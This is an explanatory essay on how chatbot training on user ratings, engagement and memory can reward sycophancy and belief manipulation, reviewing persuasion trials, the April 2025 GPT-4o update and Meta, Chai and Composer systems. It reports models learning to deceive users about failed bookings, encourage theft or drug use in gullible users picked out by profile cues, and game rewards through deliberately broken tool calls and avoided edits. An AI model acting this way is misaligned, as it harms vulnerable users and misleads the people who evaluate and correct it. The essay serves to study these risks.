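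None of the published experiments covered here tested the third chatbot. In the DeepMind trial and in Kirk's, memory carried information from one session to the next, but replies weren't selected for their effect on beliefs. In one of Hackenburg's methods, they were. A reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations predicted how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would move the participant, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for two open-source models and about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. The predictions took account of the conversation so far, so a participant's answer could change which reply came next. But the reward model was trained on other people's conversations and stayed fixed, so it couldn't detect when its predictions were wrong for a particular participant.

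Learning of this kind depends on detecting whether a belief has changed. Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict each participant's final belief from the transcript and their initial rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and adding demographics and personality scores noticeably improved only one model's predictions. So a model can roughly predict the change without a profile. Some of this accuracy may come from the initial ratings, since people who start near the end of a scale have more room to move in one direction.

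### A trial that could settle it

The trial would have to run for weeks, measure beliefs throughout, and separate a good profile from a closed loop. Participants could discuss one low-stakes but contested question, such as whether their city should replace some buses with trams, in three conversations a week for a month. The chatbot would argue for a randomly chosen side, and participants would rate their belief after each conversation. There would be four groups:

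1. The chatbot has only the current conversation.
2. It also has a fixed profile of the participant.
3. It has a record of which arguments have moved this participant, and chooses the next one accordingly.
4. It follows the sequence of arguments that the third system chose for a different participant, who started with the same opinion.

Psychologists call the fourth group a yoked control. Its members hear the same arguments as the third group, in the same order, but their reactions don't affect what comes next. If the third group's beliefs shift more than the fourth's, the loop is responsible. A difference between the first two groups would show what a profile adds by itself. With shifts as variable as in Shen's experiment, about 840 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point gap.

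Participants should also rate their belief a month after the last conversation. Hackenburg found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, but in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up. At those rates, a three-point gap would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.3 points, too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. A null result at follow-up would rule out only a large lasting effect.

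The researchers could look for a susceptible minority by repeating the procedure with the same people on several questions, switching each person between the third and fourth conditions. Someone whose beliefs shift more when the chatbot learns from them is probably susceptible if this happens on question after question, but if it happens on only one, they may just have had an unusual week.

Even if the trial found a positive result, its chatbot would have had better information than any ordinary assistant has, because participants would have rated their beliefs for it after every conversation. In a second version of the trial, only the researchers should see the ratings, and the chatbot should have to infer changes in belief from what people write.

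## What thumbs-up ratings reward

Many ordinary assistants let users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though they don't ask users what they believe after every conversation. If those ratings were a model's reward signal, the model would learn to do whatever earns a thumbs-up, which could include changing the user so that the next thumbs-up is easier to get.

### Training a model on simulated ratings

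Williams and colleagues tried this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In their main runs, the simulated users' ratings were the only reward signal.

Most methods for training on human judgments need two replies to the same prompt and a mark for the better one. Users of a real product rarely supply such pairs. The team therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that needs only single replies marked good or bad. It compares the model with an earlier copy of itself. For each reply, the quantity

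r = log( probability under the new model / probability under the earlier copy )

is positive if training has made the reply more likely. KTO adjusts the weights to raise

σ( β(r − z) ) for replies marked good, and σ( β(z − r) ) for replies marked bad.

Here *z* is a baseline for how far the model has shifted overall, β sets how strongly a shift counts, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve flattens at both ends, so a reply that has become much more likely has little further effect. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work on how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula.

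Williams and colleagues repeated a cycle of four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model holds a batch of conversations, each starting from a situation it has never seen before.
2. A second language model plays the user and scores each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top-scoring sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO updates the weights on those examples, and the new version starts the next batch.

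The third step helps explain how a rare behavior can spread. Suppose one reply in 100 encourages a user's bad habit, and simulated users always like those replies best. Only one conversation in 16 gets a thumbs-up, so encouraging replies make up 16 percent of the thumbs-up examples. Once one reply in 16 is encouraging, such replies can make up all of the thumbs-up examples. Small differences in score are enough, because the top sixteenth gets a thumbs-up whether it beats the average by five points or by half a point.

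### What the model learned

The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four settings.

| Setting | Turns | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a habit such as gambling, theft or drug use | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | 2 | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
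| Action advice | 2 | Conversations in which they took a risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch card addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Before training, the model had behaved well except in some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training. Some of it also carried over between settings. For example, a model trained only on action advice lied about bookings.

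These conversations were very short, which limits what they show about beliefs. The therapy and political conversations ended after the model's first reply, so changing a user's belief could not improve a later rating. Ratings in those two settings rewarded replies that fit what the user already wanted or believed. In the booking setting, the model got good ratings by lying to users so that they believed they had a ticket. In the action advice setting, users started out undecided, and the model got better ratings by swaying them.

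Only the two settings with two turns rewarded a change of belief. Williams and colleagues single out these two as somewhat unrealistic, because the booking tool always failed and risky choices always turned out well. They call what they found feedback gaming, as distinct from feedback tampering, in which a system changes the user more deeply and lastingly, for instance by altering their values.

### How a model can target 2 percent of users

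In the basic therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic because many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they mixed these gameable users with others who rated harmful replies badly. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

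The model could treat gameable users differently because each conversation began with a profile, labeled "AI Memory", that listed the user's job, history and character traits. A gameable user's traits might include trusting the chatbot's advice even when it seemed questionable. Other users' profiles suggested that they made their own decisions. When the researchers gave the same trained model two profiles that differed only in these traits, it gave opposite kinds of advice.

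An invented example shows how strong such a cue has to be. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. Encouragement gains five points with a gameable user and loses five with anyone else, so it pays only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. With 2 percent gameable users and no information about who they are, the model earns most by being honest with everyone. By Bayes' rule, a cue that is *L* times as common among gameable users makes encouragement pay when

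(0.02 / 0.98) × L > 1,

that is, when *L* is above 49. A profile that all but announces the user's gullibility easily meets this condition.

The model can also learn from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up runs, half of the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to treat the red profiles differently, and faster than it had with traits about gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful, which would have slowed its learning.

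They also removed the profiles entirely. When the opening messages gave only faint hints, the model struggled to tell users apart in one turn but managed it in two. When the openings were identical, the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

Training on ratings teaches the model how to treat each kind of user, and memory supplies the information it needs to identify the kind. Without memory, the model has to identify the kind again in every conversation, and it makes more mistakes when it has little information. ChatGPT's stored notes already include fears, health problems and desires, which are much more informative than a favorite color. But the colors in the experiment divided the users perfectly, and probably nothing in a real profile does.

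Targeting also makes the behavior hard to notice. Training with 2 percent gameable users did not worsen the model's scores on two standard sycophancy tests or a toxicity test. Those tests contain no profiles of gullible users, so they don't trigger the behavior.

The team also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, but in some traces it gave less benign reasons. About a man tempted to take methamphetamine to get through his shifts, it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." The instructions had pushed the model to keep looking for its deepest motive, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its replies, so the trace is weak evidence of a strategy. The difference in behavior doesn't depend on it.

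### Are simulated users good enough?

An obvious objection is that the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would like. If gameable users are those who reward harmful replies, training on their ratings will unsurprisingly produce harmful replies. Williams and colleagues answer that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and didn't try to estimate how often it would. The 2 percent result strengthens this answer, because the argument then requires only a small minority of real users to rate this way, though that minority must still exist and be recognizable.

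Real users would be better, but the researchers say that repeatedly deploying new versions to collect their ratings would be very expensive and might be unethical, given the subjects involved. They instead cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's judgments taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than outside evaluators. That is reasonable, but misleading someone about code is very different from encouraging them to steal.

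Model size seems to be less of a problem. The same harms emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the team had tuned its method less carefully for them. All of these models are far weaker than current assistants. A more capable model might recognize gameable users better, or it might start with safe behavior that is harder to train away, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

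### What real users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, lead them to value judgments that aren't their own, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. A version of Claude graded this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the scale for beliefs, moderate includes validating a questionable claim, and severe includes confirming a delusion.

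The grades were within one level of human judgments more than 95 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

The potential for severe distortion of beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

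Distorted beliefs most often developed through sycophantic validation and rarely began with Claude. A user proposed an interpretation, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Most groups of conversations with this problem escalated over time. This resembles the spirals that Dohnány and colleagues describe, but the transcripts can't show what the same users would have believed without Claude.

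The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8 percent were thumbs-up. The table compares flagged conversations with that baseline. Its last column covers conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, or to have made a judgment or taken an action that didn't fit their values.

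| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential in ordinary conversations | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate when distortion appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

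The frequencies in the second column come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The first row matters most for a feedback loop over beliefs. People who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it tended to give bad ratings, so training on ratings would discourage some of that harm. But someone who believes a false story has no reason to complain about it, so ratings can keep rewarding the replies that led them to believe it.

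Part of this contrast comes from the method, however. The researchers often identified distorted actions and judgments by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. They identified adopted beliefs partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which are likely to come with a thumbs-up. The last column would probably be somewhat different if they could have checked users' beliefs and actions directly.

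### Other reasons for the high ratings

The thumbs-up rates don't show that users preferred the distortion. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. A user might give a thumbs-up for the warmth of a conversation, or for the well-written message at the end, regardless of the distortion.

The subject of a conversation can't fully explain this pattern, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject. Subject could still matter, since people may rate relationship advice more generously than code that doesn't run, and most of the potential for distortion is in relationship advice.

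Timing is a more serious confounder because the published comparison pools all months. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months with higher ratings overall. If they were twice as common from June 2025 onward as before, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate at about 80.7 percent, 0.9 points above baseline, even if users were indifferent to distortion. So timing could explain a gap of one point, but not ten. Comparing ratings within each month would remove the problem.

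The researchers are also cautious about explaining why disempowerment potential increased. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and other things were changing too. Users may have become more comfortable sharing personal problems. Better models may also have reduced complaints about basic failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

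In months when mental health conversations made up more of the ratings, a larger share of them had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. This could mean users are drawn to such conversations. But the data cover only about 14 months, and any two quantities that rise steadily over that period will be strongly correlated. Sharma and colleagues note that such a correlation could appear even if users disliked the distortion in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

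### Who chooses to rate

Rating a conversation is optional, and Anthropic says the people who do it may not be representative of its users. They are more likely to rate a conversation that was notably good or bad, so the sample probably contains too many of both. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against comparing how common problems are in rated conversations with how common they are in ordinary use.

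This self-selection is a problem for a study of what users think, and also for a company that trains on the ratings. If 2 percent of users are gameable and they rate four times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 7.5 percent of the ratings. For encouraging them to increase reward in the invented example above, the cue that identifies them would then need to be only about 12 times as common among them as among other raters, instead of 49 times.

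Gameable users may instead rarely give ratings, in which case training would mostly reflect other users' preferences. The Claude data don't settle this, because they contain no comparison of how often vulnerable and other users give ratings.

### From ratings to a preference model

Companies can use ratings directly as a reward, or they can use scores from a preference model, a second model trained to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies would encourage disempowering ones.

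The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a bad reply, for instance by ending with a dubious claim for Claude to confirm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes *N* of those replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger *N* means stronger selection, so the method gives an idea of what training on the preference model would favor, without training a model.

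Suppose 40 percent of the replies are disempowering. If the preference model scores them no differently from other replies, the share among the selected replies stays at 40 percent whatever *N* is. With *N* = 4, a preference model that always ranked disempowering replies below the others would cut the share to under 3 percent, because it would select one only when all four were disempowering. One that always ranked them above the others would raise the share to 87 percent.

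Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Stronger selection neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor increased it much. This is better than raw thumbs-up rates might suggest, and the other qualities the preference model was trained on seem to offset some of the users' taste for agreement. The result is still not reassuring, because the researchers had chosen conversations that gave a good preference model plenty of opportunities to penalize disempowering replies.

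One of their examples makes the result look less worrying. An overwhelmed user with a report due asks the assistant to decide what they should do next. One reply tells them to eat something right away and then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. The researchers count the first as disempowering, but many people would call it a good answer. If such cases are common, the preference model may be rewarding decisiveness rather than false beliefs. The researchers also acknowledge that their automated grader was noisy and sometimes classified similar replies differently.

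### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Experiments can avoid the problem of who chooses to rate by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. The first version of Cheng and colleagues' paper (October 2025) reports two such experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be the storyteller's fault, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

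| Difference when the AI took the user's side | One written reply | Eight-round conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People liked the sycophantic AI better on every measure. But in the live experiment, the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would have guessed that participants would prefer a chatbot that flattered them to one that scolded them. Participants might have rated a chatbot that asked sensible questions and withheld judgment just as highly as the sycophantic one, or higher. The written replies were a fairer comparison because the critical ones followed the reasoning of the Reddit verdict, but they also had no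 neutral version.

The difference in quality ratings in the live experiment was fairly small given how harsh the alternative was, at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. But training can magnify small differences. Suppose half of a model's replies flatter the user, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and only the top sixteenth of replies count as thumbs-up, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments. With a 0.46-point gap, flattering replies would get about 65 percent of the thumbs-up marks.

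Participants also had trouble recognizing flattery. Some described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair, about as often as others described the critical one that way. Raters can't penalize a bias they haven't noticed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimizing for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. As evidence, they show that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. This fits their explanation, but they didn't train a model on ratings, and the sycophancy could also have come from the text the models were first trained on.

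### Separating agreement from influence

There is fairly good evidence that ratings reward agreement, at least compared with criticism, and that they can do so even when the user is wrong. There is much less evidence that they reward changing a user's beliefs. In the simulations, they did so only in the two artificial settings, and the Claude data can't show whether a conversation caused the beliefs that users expressed in it. The difference matters for training because a model that learns to agree will strengthen beliefs that users already hold, while one that learns to persuade users might give them new ones.

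A company could separate the two with an experiment on a low-stakes question, such as whether to switch from a paper planner to an app. On the first day, the chatbot would ask each participant which option they were leaning toward, then give a randomly chosen reply that agrees, stays neutral, disagrees politely, or argues for the app whatever the participant thinks. It would ask everyone for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down so that the results didn't depend on who chose to rate. Comparing the first three groups would show whether agreement earns better ratings than neutrality or polite disagreement.

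The next day, participants would say again which way they were leaning, and then everyone would receive the same advice on choosing an app. If people who had heard the argument for the app rated this advice more highly than people who had received the neutral reply, the first day's persuasion would have raised the second day's ratings, which is the effect the incentive argument depends on. If this effect didn't appear, even though the argument had changed people's minds, ratings would offer little reward for persuasion beyond the rating of the persuasive reply itself.

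Detecting a rise in the thumbs-up rate from 80 to 82 percent would take about 6,000 people in each group, which is few for a company with millions of users. The company should also ask for the ratings again a month later, when participants have lived with their decision. If agreeable replies have lost their advantage by then, the high ratings came partly from asking too early. If the advantage remains, either the agreement did no harm that people noticed, or participants still believe what the chatbot told them. Only checking the advice could show which explanation is right.

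## How user reactions change the model

Thumbs-up ratings change a chatbot only when a company uses them. The company can add them to the data for the next round of training, which changes the weights for everyone. It can use ratings and usage metrics, such as how often people return, to decide which version to release. It can also update a model within hours of users' reactions (online learning), or fine-tune part of a model for one person. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which involved both training on ratings and a release decision.

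### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI builds a ChatGPT update by testing many small changes to its training process separately and then combining them. The April update to GPT-4o, then the default model, combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

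Two changes can each pass a separate test and still fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one. The new signal from ratings favors the flattering reply by 0.25 points, and a change involving memory favors it by 0.2. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher overall, so a test of that change finds no problem. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.05 points higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

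OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favorable results and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

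The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details missing from OpenAI's post. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and a handful reached the A/B test. The winner was a version called HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking, but the company released it.

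OpenAI's account and the Times's don't fully agree. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. The Times also reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, while in its post OpenAI blamed a combination of changes. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the new user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

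User reactions probably weren't the only cause of the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. One of them was GG, the version that OpenAI later restored, which dated from late March, before OpenAI added the new signal.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. People involved in the training call this "local user preference optimization", in a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes on the article. Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so people probably liked them for other reasons.

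Complaints changed ChatGPT much faster than ratings did. Within two days of the update's full release, they had helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update. But the complaints came only from people who noticed the flattery.

### Choosing the version people return to

If HH won partly because people came back to it, OpenAI's release process closed a feedback loop even though each candidate's weights stayed fixed during the test. After a day of conversations, a user might have come to believe that ChatGPT understood them unusually well, and that belief could affect whether they opened it again the next morning. OpenAI counted the return visits and gave the winning version to everyone, so users' beliefs could influence which version it released without anyone measuring those beliefs.

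Choosing among a handful of versions is much weaker selection than training on millions of replies, but it can add up. Suppose a company tests five candidates whose return rates vary at random. The best of the five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If return rates and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.3 across candidates, the winner's expected sycophancy is

0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35

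standard deviations above the average candidate's. If each new batch of candidates varies around the last winner, five releases add about 1.7 standard deviations of sycophancy, although nobody wanted any. The correlation is made up, and it could be negative if flattery drives enough people away. Tests for sycophancy before the final choice would also reduce the effect.

Return rates gradually became important at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among researchers, who asked why it mattered whether people used the product. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of 5 percent more daily users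 by the end of the year.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches return visits because people come back to things they find useful. That must explain many of the visits, such as when someone who got a good recipe on Monday asks for another on Tuesday. But a return visit looks the same in the data when someone comes back to hear more about their supposed mathematical genius. A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, among those who used ChatGPT the most. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it is a reason not to treat every extra visit as a success.

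### Rewarding replies that people like

Several companies have published figures on changing live products in response to users' reactions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research selected the characters' replies in its chat app. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used heart-shaped "Love" reactions to train its assistant, Meta AI, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the fastest published schedule for updating a model, in this case a coding agent called Composer.

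| System | Reactions used | Time between versions | Result in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's characters | Whether users kept talking and didn't ask for a new reply | None; the chatbot's weights didn't change | 30% better retention after 30 days |
| Meta AI | Love reactions | Not published; a training run took one to two days | Up to 28% more Love reactions |
| Meta's AI characters | Mostly annotators' choices, plus predicted user reactions | About a month | Engagement rose with 7 of 8 new versions |
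| Composer | Users' responses to its work | As little as five hours | 2.3% more edits kept, 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |

Chai's method changed what users read without retraining the chatbot. At every turn, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the one that scored highest on a separate reward model trained on earlier users' behavior. The score depended on the recent conversation, so a user's answer to one reply could influence the choice of the next. Hackenburg and colleagues selected persuasive replies in much the same way, but their reward model predicted changes in belief rather than whether people would stay.

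The results depended heavily on which replies were selected. Selecting replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6 percent longer and raised the share of users still active after 30 days by 12.1 percent. Selecting replies that users wouldn't ask to replace made conversations 3.6 percent longer but raised that share by 24.7 percent. Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations.

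Han and colleagues used Love reactions to change the model's parameters. Users leave a Love reaction on about one Meta AI reply in 1,000, so the team trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one. They used its predictions as a reward with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. When the Love weight was 0.3, Love reactions rose by 28 percent, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, compared with 4 percent when the Love weight was 0.1.

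The replies became more cheerful and included more goodbyes. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells had high predicted scores. At the largest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and Meta AI sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's interpretation is hard to check. The model that predicted these reactions was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from nonfactual ones. A reward based on such predictions would probably do little to discourage a warm reply that confirmed a false suspicion, so other rewards would have to do that.

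Nie and colleagues openly set out to increase engagement, but they were warier of training on raw reactions. Their main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team decided against using predicted thumbs-up ratings directly in reinforcement learning because users often skipped the rating after a useful clarifying question and gave it at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. They used the predictions only to help choose example replies for training.

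The team still judged each version by users' behavior. For a week, about 10 percent of traffic went to the new version and 10 percent to the old one. The team compared how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth). The largest gain in breadth was 8.8 percent. With version 12, depth fell by 2.9 percent, even though the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user traffic. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and kept later versions closer to the old ones.

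The live test caught the fault in version 12 because the fault made people less engaged. A fault that makes people more engaged would pass the same test, as apparently happened with HH at OpenAI.

Nie and colleagues also tested how much fresh data helps by training two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The fresh prompts gave 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. A company that wants engagement therefore has a reason to retrain sooner, which would also shorten any loop over users' beliefs. Neither Chai nor Meta reported measuring those beliefs, so the higher engagement could have come entirely from livelier conversation.

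### Online learning in code and conversation

Composer is a model that works inside Cursor, a tool for programmers. In each cycle, its developers collect billions of tokens from people using the current version, convert the users' responses into rewards, adjust the weights, test the result and release it. A cycle takes five hours, which is about 350 times as fast as OpenAI's average for major GPT-4o updates.

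Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The developers originally threw out examples in which it had incorrectly called a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because those attempts never counted against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

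Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done. That's plausible for code, since a programmer can run it and will be annoyed if it doesn't work. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which tested a small model that learns from feedback every night, similarly recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her sister left her out on purpose can't check the answer by running it. Composer shows that frequent retraining on live reactions is feasible, but is weak evidence about what the same schedule would do to a conversational assistant.

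Tay is the usual cautionary example of a chatbot learning from conversation. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and other offensive messages. Some of those messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft gave little technical detail, so it isn't clear how much Tay's underlying model changed that day. In any case, users influencing the chatbot is only part of the feedback loop discussed here, which also requires the chatbot to influence users' beliefs.

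Newer methods try to learn from ordinary replies instead of buttons. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model look back at its own answer after it has received the user's next message. For every word in the answer, they calculate

log( probability with the user's next message / probability without it ).

If a user asks for a plain yes or no and complains about getting a full sentence, the surplus words become less likely once the model takes the complaint into account. Those words therefore get negative scores, and training makes the model less likely to produce them in future. The researchers trained small open models on about 14,000 logged conversations with real people, and most results on standard tests improved.

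Training with the same formula could also make a model more likely to agree with users. Suppose the woman answers a cautious reply with "No, she did it on purpose." After reading this objection, a model that tends to give way would assign a higher probability to an agreeable answer, so training would push it to agree before she objects. This follows from the formula and a known weakness of chatbots, but only an experiment could measure the size of the effect.

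*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains personal agents during use, from users' corrections, repeated requests and explicit feedback. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that updates a numerical description of each user after every turn, without changing the model's weights. The method counts words such as "thanks" in the user's next message as a reward and words such as "incorrect" as a penalty, then favors or avoids the memories it just used. This would be a fast feedback loop around one user, and it could reward misleading answers, because a user who has just been misled may well say thanks.

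These are research methods. OpenAI and Meta describe nothing similar for a general chat assistant in their accounts. Meta's characters come closest among the conversational products, but their versions were weeks apart.

### Fine-tuning for one person

A model trained on one person's reactions could adapt to that person's beliefs without other people's ratings interfering. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a slow version of this on real people. A group of 1,500 participants rated replies from various chatbots in 2023, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned two years later to talk to models trained on those ratings.

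The personal part of the model was small. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on everyone's ratings, and at the same time learned a short code for each participant, which the model receives before the prompt as if it were ten extra words. The code for one person is a mixture,

code = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …,

where the components *V* are the same for everyone and the amounts *w* belong to that person. A second model used the pooled ratings without personal codes. Participants compared both with ordinary Llama and with a version that received a written profile, without knowing which was which.

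| Model | Chosen as best after the first reply | Rating compared with ordinary Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from other people's ratings, and the personal code added about 1.5 points. The written profile did worse than no profile, largely because it led to shorter replies and participants liked long ones. The two fine-tuned models wrote longer replies than ordinary Llama. Length explained much of the pooled model's advantage, but the personal model kept a significant lead after the researchers adjusted for length.

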